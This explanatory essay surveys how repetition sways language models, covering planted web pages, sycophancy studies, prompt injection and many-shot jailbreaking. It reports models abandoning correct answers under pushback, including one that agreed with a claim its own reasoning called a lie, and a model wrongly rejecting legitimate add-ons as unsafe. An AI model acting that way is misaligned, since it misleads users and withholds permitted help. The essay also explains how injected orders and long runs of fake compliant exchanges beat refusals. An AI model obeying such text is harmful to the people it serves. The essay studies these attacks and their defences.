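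The researchers also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its coding rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's breakdown lists those two kinds of answer separately, so the last criticism is hard to assess without seeing the answers. The second audit's methods were better documented, but it used only 13 different questions. Neither audit sampled the questions people ordinarily ask, so the 33 and 5 percent figures don't estimate how often a typical user would see these claims.

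The two explanations are also more compatible than they sound. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, and anyone can create a gap by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Liu, Hong and colleagues did this with their made-up concept. Their results support the data-void account of when planted material gets through, and also show that someone can exploit a void on purpose.

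Neither audit tested whether the number of Pravda articles mattered. For an obscure claim, one article may be enough for a model to repeat it, in which case the millions of others have no effect on that answer. Discounting copies wouldn't help, because the claim would still have one source and nothing to contradict it. A summarizer could do better by saying that it found the claim only on one network of sites and found no independent reporting.

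### What the companies' rules cover

Google's spam policies ban keyword stuffing and links made mainly to raise a page's ranking. In March 2024 Google added a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages, written by people or software, mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help readers. Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results. Microsoft's guidelines for Bing also ban keyword stuffing, link schemes, and text meant to plant instructions for its language models.

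Google's rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which isn't visible to a model reading the pages. AI companies' usage policies mostly cover the people who use their models. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids customers from running influence operations with Claude, but someone can publish pages for Claude to find without being a customer.

Enforcing rules against publishers requires detecting their pages. *GEO-Flag* (2026) proposes a benchmark for part of that task, recognizing pages optimized for AI search. Martinez warns that an overly strict filter could penalize small businesses for describing their own products.

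Models can also be too suspicious. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test, partly by flagging planted results as possibly coordinated. Chen and colleagues then asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. In 8 of 10 cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe, even though none of the search results were planted. GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly in all 10 cases without planted pages, but when the researchers planted three pages about a nonexistent add-on, it recommended that add-on in all 10.

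## Repeated instructions

Web publishers repeat text to influence models that other people are using. Users also repeat themselves, such as by sending a question twice, putting the same rule at both ends of a long prompt, or telling the model again that it has made a mistake.

### Sending the whole prompt twice

Leviathan and colleagues tested the simplest case by giving seven models each prompt twice in a row. When the models answered without reasoning first, repeating the prompt significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was loose, but a change with no effect would have produced only about seven significant results, roughly half of them negative.

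The improvement was especially large on two tasks designed to show the effect. In one, the model saw a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21 percent of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97 percent with two. Because attention is causal, the model processes the first copy of the list before it reaches the question, but it processes the second copy with the question already in its context. Multiple-choice scores also rose more when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gains did not come from length alone.

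The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers told the models to think step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which gives them a second reading anyway. The tests used models available in early 2025, and many newer models reason by default, so repetition probably helps users less now.

Repeating only the question seems to change accuracy very little. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on three sets of reading questions, with the question appearing one, three or five times in each prompt. Accuracy rose by as much as 6 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

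In the main set-up, the document came first, so extra copies of the question could not change how the model processed the document. Another version put the question on both sides of the document. This should have helped for the same reason that doubling the prompt does, but GPT-4o-mini got 58 percent of one collection right with the question only after the document and 56 percent with it on both sides. The kind of task may explain the difference. A model reading about a battle will probably register the date even if it hasn't seen the question yet, but it is less likely to register which name comes 25th in a list.

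Doubling a prompt can't indicate which part matters most, because every part appears twice, so the gains must come from better comprehension. Software that deletes all duplicate text before the model reads it would remove those gains. Strict repetition invariance would therefore reduce performance even when nobody is using repetition for emphasis.

### Repeating only the instructions

Repeating only the instructions, not the question, could make them more prominent. In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) gave seven models 300 medical multiple-choice questions and told them to answer under eight headings, without choosing an answer before the third. The instruction appeared in the system message (where developers put standing instructions), before the question, after it, or in several of these places. An automatic check recorded whether each response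 completed all eight parts.

| Place of the instruction | Copies | Passed the full check | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 1 | 88.8% | 60.4% |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| After the question | 1 | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| System message and before | 2 | 91.5% | 60.3% |
| System message and after | 2 | 94.5% | 60.6% |
| Before and after | 2 | 93.5% | 59.7% |
| All three | 3 | 93.2% | 60.1% |

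On average, a second copy of the instruction raised the pass rate from 90.2 to 93.2 percent and didn't change accuracy, which stayed at 60.2 percent. Position mattered about as much as the number of copies, since one copy before the question did better than two copies before it. A third copy didn't improve on the best pairs.

The second copy also raised the share of responses that chose an answer too early from 1.5 to 2.3 percent, and a third raised it to 3.1 percent, although every copy told the model not to do this. Lavrenko then did a blind comparison of 30 pairs in which the software had marked only the response with the extra copy as compliant. She saw no difference in 20 pairs and preferred the response with the extra copy in the other 10. A second copy is therefore reasonable when a program needs every heading in place, but it won't help a person reading the answer much.

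### What emphasis tells a listener

People infer more from a repeated instruction than its literal meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by following four maxims. They should give as much information as is needed and no more (quantity), say only what they have good reason to believe (quality), stay relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for an interpretation under which the speaker is still cooperating.

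Suppose a council clerk asks a model to summarize the library comments and writes "leave out people's names" at both the top and the bottom. The second line adds no information, so it seems to break the maxims of quantity and manner. If the clerk is cooperating and knows that the first line was clear, she must have had another reason to repeat it. Perhaps a leaked name would cause serious trouble, or an earlier summary included names. Either way, the model should check its draft for names with extra care, and follow this rule if it conflicts with a request for lively quotations. The repetition doesn't broaden the rule, so the summary can still include street names.

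This reasoning fails if nobody chose to repeat the line. Software often assembles prompts from several templates, and two of them may contain the same rule by accident. Grice observed more generally that surplus information can mislead listeners into thinking it was provided for a particular reason.

Developers' advice on prompts fits this account fairly well. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, from April 2025, recommended putting instructions both before and after a long document, because this worked better in its tests than either position alone. The same guide said that capital letters were generally unnecessary and could make the model follow a rule too strictly. Anthropic's guide to its Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models similarly warned that forceful wording added to make older models use a tool more often could make the newer ones use it too often. It suggested a plain instruction instead.

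Both companies were discouraging a kind of emphasis that had once been useful. A developer who emphasizes an instruction because the last model ignored her means only "do this". But a model that already follows plain instructions may take the emphasis to mean "do this even where it hardly applies", which is the mistake Grice described.

### A user who won't take no for an answer

Users are the best authority on what they want, so it makes sense for their emphasis to affect a summary's style or contents. They have no such authority over facts. If a model correctly reports that the library opens on Saturdays and the user writes "no, it doesn't" three times, the second and third messages add hardly any evidence to the first.

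The first challenge may still be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of its answer, and users challenge 30 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. A challenge then divides the odds that the answer is right by three, from 9:1 to 3:1, so the model should be 75 percent sure. It should check its work, but without new evidence it should keep its answer. If users who have challenged an answer once are equally likely to persist whether they are right or wrong, they are, in Goldman's terms, followers of their own earlier opinion, and the next challenge should not change the model's confidence.

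Grice added that a speaker who insists too much may make listeners doubt he is as certain as he claims. Models tend to make the opposite mistake and give in to a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

A model that never changed its mind would avoid sycophancy and be useless in other ways. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, therefore measured two things on four-option questions. When the model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one. When it was wrong, the user suggested the right one. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates:

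selectivity = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers abandoned

Nee and colleagues reported results for ten models, including these six.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
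| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, so its perfect record on corrections is not evidence of judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost the same selectivity, but one seldom changed a correct answer and the other did so nearly half the time. A single score doesn't show this difference, which would matter a lot to someone choosing a model for medical questions.

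The table shows that GPT-4o-mini resisted explicit suggestions, but it was less resistant to other challenges. Nee and colleagues also had the user express doubt, or claim that an expert or textbook disagreed. Only 38 percent of the model's initially correct answers survived all three kinds of challenge, so doubt and appeals to authority must have overturned more than half of them. The models tested are small or more than a year old. Each challenge came only once, so the results show how models respond to unsupported pushback rather than to repetition.

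### Persuaded or merely agreeing

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much sycophancy comes from a useful habit, revising an answer when the context contains new information. On this view, the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight. Researchers often attribute sycophancy instead to training that rewards models for pleasing people.

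The study tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. Each model got questions it could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models accepted the claim more often from the user than from a neutral third party, and most often by far from an outside source that seemed credible. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

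In another test, the researchers told the models that a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false belief had about the same effect as before. A model that was only trying to please the user should have gone back to the correct answer.

This makes sycophancy harder to remove. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 accepted 21 percent of those from the user and 27 percent of those from a credible source. Sonnet 5 accepted 78 and 98 percent, respectively. Opus would score much better than Sonnet on a test that measured only sycophancy, but it also ignored most of the good advice. Warning the models in the prompt against deferring to the user made them less responsive to credible sources too.

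Shapira and colleagues found the same connection inside two smaller models. In each model, they set 1,000 of its billions of internal numbers to zero, choosing ones that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A developer who trains a summarizer to resist pressure should therefore check that it still accepts real corrections.

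Results from longer conversations are less clear. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who was confidently wrong and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. Each of the 100 questions was based on a false assumption, and this table shows the percentage of questions on which each model had endorsed the assumption by a given turn.

| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
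|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 |

On questions that assumed a stereotype, the same four models had given in on between 20 and 62 percent by turn 25.

These rates could only go up, because a conversation ended the first time the model gave in, so they don't show that each message worked better than the last. Of the 75 questions still open after turn 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 20 during the next five turns. It gave in on 20 of the remaining 55 during the last fifteen turns, so later messages succeeded less often on average. This doesn't show that the model grew more resistant, because the questions on which it was easiest to sway had already dropped out. A persistent user may succeed mainly by getting more attempts.

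The simulated user also had to bring a new argument each turn, even a bad one, so the test didn't measure the effect of saying the same thing 25 times. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a weakening answer. According to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the University of Cincinnati, where one of the researchers works, says AI companies have made substantial changes since its research on repeated pushback.

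Tang and colleagues could read the written reasoning of some models. In 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analyzed where a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct position. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars with electromagnetic sensors. It later agreed with the user that the lights weigh the cars, though its reasoning identified this as a lie.

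That looks like pleasing the user, which Shapira and colleagues found little sign of. Both findings may be right, because Shapira and colleagues attached a single claim to a multiple-choice question, while the other finding comes from a long argument with a user who keeps insisting. A model could be persuaded in the first case and agree without being persuaded in the second. That would affect the fix, because better judgment about evidence won't help a model that already has the right answer and doesn't give it.

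### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. From highest to lowest, the ranks are the document's own fixed rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it.

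This ranking does not depend on how many times an instruction appears. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one, so a user who asks three times for names and then once for no names should get no names. The document also says that commands, moral appeals or arguments in lower-ranked messages should not change how the model interprets higher-ranked rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to insult him for fun. He needs to ask only once, because the rule against abuse is a default. The model should refuse to help him make a bomb, however many times he asks.

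In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the subsection also warns against generalizing too far from this context or letting it override the details of a request. A user who has asked for short answers in ten conversations probably prefers them, but if she now asks for a full report, she should get one.

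Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody really wants. The model should raise a consequence the user has missed and then leave the decision to the user. This approach suits repeated demands for something within the user's rights, such as sending an angry email, better than factual disputes, because the user's decision can't make a false claim true.

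Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment and character. It has Claude take instructions from Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products with Claude) and users, and generally trust them in that order, though operators can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. The constitution asks Claude to keep its values under persistent pressure. If someone argues for violating one of a short list of absolute prohibitions, Claude can find the argument plausible and still refuse.

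The constitution also covers text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the operator. If following the text would make Claude more cautious, for instance by not swearing, Claude can comply, because a user is entitled to ask for that anyway. If following it would lift a restriction, Claude should be wary unless something confirms that the text came from the operator, and repetition would not confirm that.

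### Instructions from strangers

The same principle applies to prompt injection. The clerk's second "leave out people's names" is useful because she was already entitled to give the instruction, and repeating it makes her priorities clearer. A resident who fills his comment with orders to any AI reading it also makes his wishes clear, but the clerk didn't ask residents to direct the summary, and repeating the orders doesn't give him the right to do so. The summarizer should ignore the orders, though it might tell the clerk that they were there.

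Under a strict ranking of authority, repetition can't override the clerk, because no number of instructions from a lower level can outweigh one from a higher level. If authority were instead a matter of degree, enough repetition eventually could. Suppose a model gave the clerk's instruction a weight of 10 and an instruction in a comment a weight of 1. Eleven copies of the comment would then outweigh hers, and pasting eleven copies takes almost no effort. With a strict ranking, the clerk can still delegate, for example by asking the model to follow the formatting rules in an attached style guide. Repetition inside that guide would then be a sign of emphasis again, but only about formatting.

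Ranking instructions is harder to build into a model than to write down, because attention works more like the weighted scheme and all the text arrives as one sequence. Developers have to train the model to respect the ranking or enforce it with other software. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model on examples in which it had to ignore conflicting instructions from less privileged text. The model then resisted attacks considerably better, including some kinds that were not in its training.

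But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites later evidence that such rankings are unreliable, and that models respond more to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal markers of who is speaking. Credible-sounding sources similarly swayed models in the sycophancy experiments. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from several AI companies and universities tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time.

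A design called CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, relies less on the model's judgment. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model processes the untrusted documents but can't take actions. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. An instruction in a document can't add a step to the plan, however often it appears, because the planning model never receives the document. In its 2025 tests, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for a system without them.

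CaMeL's guarantees cover actions such as sending an email or moving a file, but not the wording of a summary, because the second model still has to read the comments to write it. The resident's orders can't make the system email his neighbours' addresses to him, but they could still lead it to describe the library plan more favourably than the comments do.

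## Long runs of similar examples

A user can also direct a model without writing an instruction, by showing it finished examples of a task. When a prompt contained the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability, though the prompt didn't mention the word "nationality". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from its context, without any change to its weights. Here the user intends the repetition as a signal. The line about Einstein alone could be the start of a biography, but a second line of the same form suggests a list of nationalities.

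### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the Einstein prompt to illustrate a theory. In the theory, each example is evidence about which task the prompt contains, and the model's prediction is an average over the possible tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = total, over all tasks, of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

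As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability goes to one task, which determines the answer. Xie and colleagues proved this for a simplified setting, provided the tasks are different enough to tell apart.

Suppose a shop gives a model some reviews labelled "good" or "bad", without explaining whether the labels rate the product or the delivery. The model starts with a 10 percent probability that they rate the delivery. Each review praises the product, complains that it came late and is labelled "bad". For such a review, "bad" has a 90 percent probability if the labels rate the delivery and a 30 percent probability if they rate the product, so each example triples the odds that the labels rate the delivery.

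| Examples | Probability that the labels rate delivery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 6 | 99% |

The probability rises fastest in the middle and then levels off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports the same S-shaped growth in language models. A Bayesian model fitted to their behaviour predicted where that behaviour would suddenly change.

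Multiplying by three each time is correct only if the examples are independent, as Xie and colleagues assumed. If the shop pasted one review four times, the probability should be 25 percent rather than 90, because the copies would have the same label whichever task was correct. Near-duplicates have a similar problem, since they tend to be consistent with the same set of tasks. A hundred copies of "[a, b, c] → c" can't show whether the task is to give the last item or the third, but one example with a four-item list would.

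*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares adding new examples to a prompt with repeating the existing ones, using simple tasks such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. New examples raised accuracy, while repeats left it largely unchanged. The paper explains this using a simplified attention head that averages over K examples. The random variation in the head's output shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K if the examples are independent, but copies don't reduce it. Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the repeats also made the model more confident.

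Repeating an example occasionally helps. *VL-ICL Bench* (2024) found that duplicating a single example improved a model's performance on a task that paired images with new names, but did not consistently help on other tasks. The repetition may help a model that didn't fully process the example the first time, as doubling a whole prompt does.

It is less clear that models reason in this Bayesian way. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the theory into a formula for how performance changes with the number of examples. On seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, it fitted about as well as formulas with no Bayesian basis, so they don't claim to have proved the theory. Their formula also gives every example the same weight, so it would treat a pasted copy as a new example. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a more direct objection, that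 models violate the martingale property. If a Bayesian reader expects 60 percent of labels to be positive, and the next label is drawn from that prediction, the reader's updated expectation should still average 60 percent, but models' predictions apparently drift. The theory is probably best treated as a standard for how examples should affect a model and a rough description of how they do.

### Leaning towards the most common label

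Early models often copied the answers in their examples instead of working out the task. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favoured whichever label appeared most often in its examples, which they called majority label bias. When the prompt contained four example facts, 50.2 percent of the model's answers repeated an answer from those examples, although repeating one was correct only 24.7 percent of the time.

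An example's position could matter more than how often its label appeared. When shown three positive film reviews followed by one negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. Reordering the same four examples could raise its accuracy from 54 percent, close to guessing, to 93 percent.

To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which should be equally likely to be labeled positive or negative. In one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive. They then divided the model's probabilities for real reviews by its probabilities for "N/A". A review rated 60 percent positive and 40 percent negative would score 0.97 for positive (0.60/0.618) and 1.05 for negative (0.40/0.382), so its label would change to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

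*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) attributes the bias to attention adding up across occurrences of a label. Removing one example labelled "foo" reduced total attention to "foo" and increased attention to the competing label "bar", as expected from the softmax formula.

A model can reasonably lean somewhat towards the more common label. If the shop's examples are a random sample and three quarters are positive, a new review has a three in four chance of being positive before anyone reads it. But people often choose examples to illustrate a task without considering how common each label is, and then the proportions don't indicate how likely a new review is to be positive.

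Newer work mostly finds a weaker bias. *Beyond Performance* (2024) found that uneven labels had only a minor effect on most tasks in three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, unless the imbalance was extreme. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports less bias in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But in *BiasICL* (2025), when models examined medical images for cancer or a collapsed lung, their rate of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. Perhaps models rely on the proportion of positive examples when an image is hard to read.

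Accuracy still falls sharply when every example has the same label, at least in small models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples labeled "cat", then a description of a dog to label. Their accuracy was 12 percent or less, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 86 percent right with balanced labels, 42 percent with seven "cat" labels out of eight, and none with eight.

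In another test, the labels were a mix of five nonsense words. The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian theory because varied nonsense should be uninformative, but that doesn't seem right. The labels don't show which nonsense word belongs with which animal, but eight answers without "dog" are good evidence that the ninth won't be "dog".

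In Liu's measurements inside Llama-3.2-1B, with eight "cat" labels in the context, the middle layers favoured the correct answer, "dog", almost every time, but later layers replaced it with "cat". The model had evidently identified the dog before it followed the pattern. Most of the models tested had no instruction training. In one instruction-trained model, the usual chat format narrowed the gap between balanced and uniform labels to 18 points, but the benefit varied by model family.

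### Examples that weaken refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that a long run of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests can jailbreak a model. Five exchanges had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 were enough to jailbreak all five models tested, which came from four developers.

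The attack had only recently become practical. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), an account for general readers, explains that the longest context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more since the start of 2023. Anthropic warned other developers about the attack before publishing.

Examples from many categories of harm weakened refusals in another category, while examples from one narrow category didn't. The Bayesian theory would suggest this, because near-identical examples leave open the possibility that the assistant complies on only one subject. Defenders therefore can't rely on a filter that only looks for examples on the same subject as the final request.

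Anil and colleagues found that the effect followed a power law:

−(average log P(harmful response | n examples)) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the harmful response is unlikely and falls towards zero as that response becomes certain. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. The line's intercept, log C, is its height at one example, and researchers use it to indicate how well the model resists with little or no prompting. The exponent α is the steepness of the line, which shows how quickly the model learns from further examples. The left side can't fall below K, however long the prompt.

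The table shows the probabilities the formula gives for four sets of invented parameters. The first column of results is the baseline, and each of the others changes one parameter.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C raised to 16 | α cut to 0.25 | K raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.25% |
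| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% | 0.67% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 1.1% |

Doubling C looks impressive at one example, but an attacker can undo it by using four times as many. Halving α helps more as the prompt gets longer. Raising K to 4 keeps the probability below 1.8 percent at any length. (The formula describes the probability of one particular response, word for word, so real values are far lower than these, and researchers measure the rate of successful jailbreaks separately.)

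### Training that only delays the effect

Anthropic's usual safety training raised the intercept and left the exponent unchanged, as in the table's "C raised to 16" column. Extra training on examples of the attack, with up to ten harmful exchanges per prompt, had the same effect. Either kind of training may be enough for a model with a short context, but not for one whose context can hold several novels.

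Arora and colleagues described a similar pattern in Bayesian terms when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The training lowered the model's starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. A low starting probability gives limited protection because a few more examples can offset it. In the case of the shop's reviews, if training had cut the initial odds on "delivery" from 1:9 to 1:729, four more examples would make up the difference.

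Harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, followed the same kind of power law. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper curves, which fits their tendency to learn better from examples. Anil and colleagues worried that a defence against the attack might damage ordinary in-context learning, since the attack seems to rely on the same mechanisms.

Changing the prompt worked better in one of their tests. With 205 harmful examples, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the start lowered that only to 54 percent. Adding written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2 percent. This may be because the harmful examples outnumbered the few refusals, a disadvantage that wouldn't apply to warnings, since they aren't examples. Anil and colleagues didn't measure whether the warnings made the model less useful for legitimate requests.

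### Flattening the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) had more success with training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They tested two defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts of up to 8,192 tokens.

The first defense was to clean the input. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A company that hosts a model can remove these markers from text the user submits, so an attacker can only imitate them. The second defense was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a run of bad replies followed by a good one. The rest were ordinary chats and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

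The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged appropriate after the longest runs tested, which had up to 48 examples.

| Test | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insulting the user | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

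Cleaning flattened the curve for harmful requests but didn't change its slope for insults. Fine-tuning flattened it further. In three of the four tests, the curve no longer fell as examples were added, and in the other, the first set of harmful requests, it still fell slightly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that failures in that test would begin at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens, which is four times the length they tested. Many current models can process far more than 32,000 tokens.

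These results conflict with those of Anil and colleagues, who could not change the slope by training. Ackerman and Panickssery think the results differ because their own training data included attacks with imitation markers. Without those attacks, the model's resistance didn't extend to new kinds of attack. They also suspect cleaning worked so well partly because a small model has trouble recognizing the imitations. That seems plausible, because changing the markers in Anil and colleagues' experiments moved the intercept and left the slope much the same. Cleaning alone may therefore work less well for a stronger model.

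Only one task directly tested ordinary in-context learning, and the model did as well on it after fine-tuning as before. The model saw rows of ones and zeros beside matching rows of "odd" and "even", and had to work out the rule without instructions. After fine-tuning, it also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its score on a standard conversation test fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10.

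Long, friendly conversations were the exception. Claude Sonnet 3.5 compared replies at the end of real chats and preferred the original model's 53 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22 percent. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists, but its replies were just as appropriate when judged on their own. A puzzle about odd and even numbers also doesn't test whether the model still picks up tone from examples, the ability that a defence against learned insults seems most likely to damage.

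There is little evidence about current models. Anil and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Ackerman and Panickssery tested a small one from 2024. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes another defence, so researchers evidently don't regard the problem as solved. The strongest models of late 2026 may resist much longer runs, but these studies can't show whether adding examples has no effect on those models or whether they only start out more resistant.

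### Examples and permission

A model that continues a run of harmful replies may have read the evidence correctly. Anyone who had read 200 exchanges in which an assistant complied would guess that it complied in the next one too. The mistake is to treat that prediction as a reason to comply, because examples can settle how to do a task but not whether the model is allowed to do it.

Suppose the council's software forbids the model to name residents, and a clerk gives it twenty old summaries to imitate, all of which use bullet points and name residents. The model should use bullet points and leave out the names, and it should do the same if she gives it two hundred.

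Examples can still clarify a rule when they come from the person who made it. If the clerk wrote "leave out people's names", and every summary she supplies names the councillors but no residents, she probably meant only residents' names. Three summaries would show this about as well as thirty. Summaries that a resident pastes into his comment have no more authority than his orders would, so they shouldn't affect even the bullet points.

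## Building and training a summarizer that is not swayed by copies

A developer can limit the effect of copies by changing the text before the model reads it, or by training the model. Changing the text gives firmer guarantees, because ordinary software counts the copies. But both methods require identifying which texts share a source.

### Finding duplicates

The simplest filter computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost always different for others. It catches a press release that six newspapers print word for word, but misses a copy with one changed comma. Other filters measure overlap, for example with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both sentences divided by the number that appear in either.

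*Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses this measure in a system that splits long documents into overlapping chunks and summarizes each one. The system then removes duplicate sentences, counting two sentences as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.75. This is fairly safe because the duplicates come from the overlap between chunks, so removing one doesn't discard independent evidence.

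The same threshold works badly on documents by different writers. Suppose one document contains the sentence "Closing the library on Mondays would save £40,000 a year", and the filter compares it with two others.

| Other sentence | Similarity | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the library on Mondays would save £4,000 a year | 9/11 = 0.82 | Remove |
| The town could cut its costs by £40,000 annually with a Monday closure | 3/20 = 0.15 | Keep |

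The filter removes a sentence that contradicts the original but keeps one that paraphrases it. Lowering the threshold enough to remove the paraphrase would remove even more contradictions.

### Grouping documents by source

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu and colleagues propose grouping documents by their shared source. Within each group, the software removes exact copies and joins the remaining passages into one record. The model then receives one record per group. In their formula, the total evidence is a sum over groups:

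evidence = a(contents of group 1) + a(contents of group 2) + …

The function a turns a group's contents into a contribution that can't exceed a fixed limit, however many pages the group contains. Another copy leaves the contents unchanged, so the contribution stays the same. A new passage can change the contribution within that limit.

Which stories are grouped together depends on the claim. If one of the six newspapers also interviewed the librarian about staffing, its story is grouped with the other five for the £40,000 saving but counts as a separate source on staffing.

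The summarizer needs to know which records belong together, not only how many groups they form. Liu and colleagues prove this with four records that can form two pairs in different ways. Suppose two records give savings of £40,000 and £25,000, a third states "this estimate leaves out redundancy pay", and a fourth states "this estimate includes redundancy pay". Either way of matching caveats to estimates gives two sources, but one way attaches each caveat to the wrong estimate.

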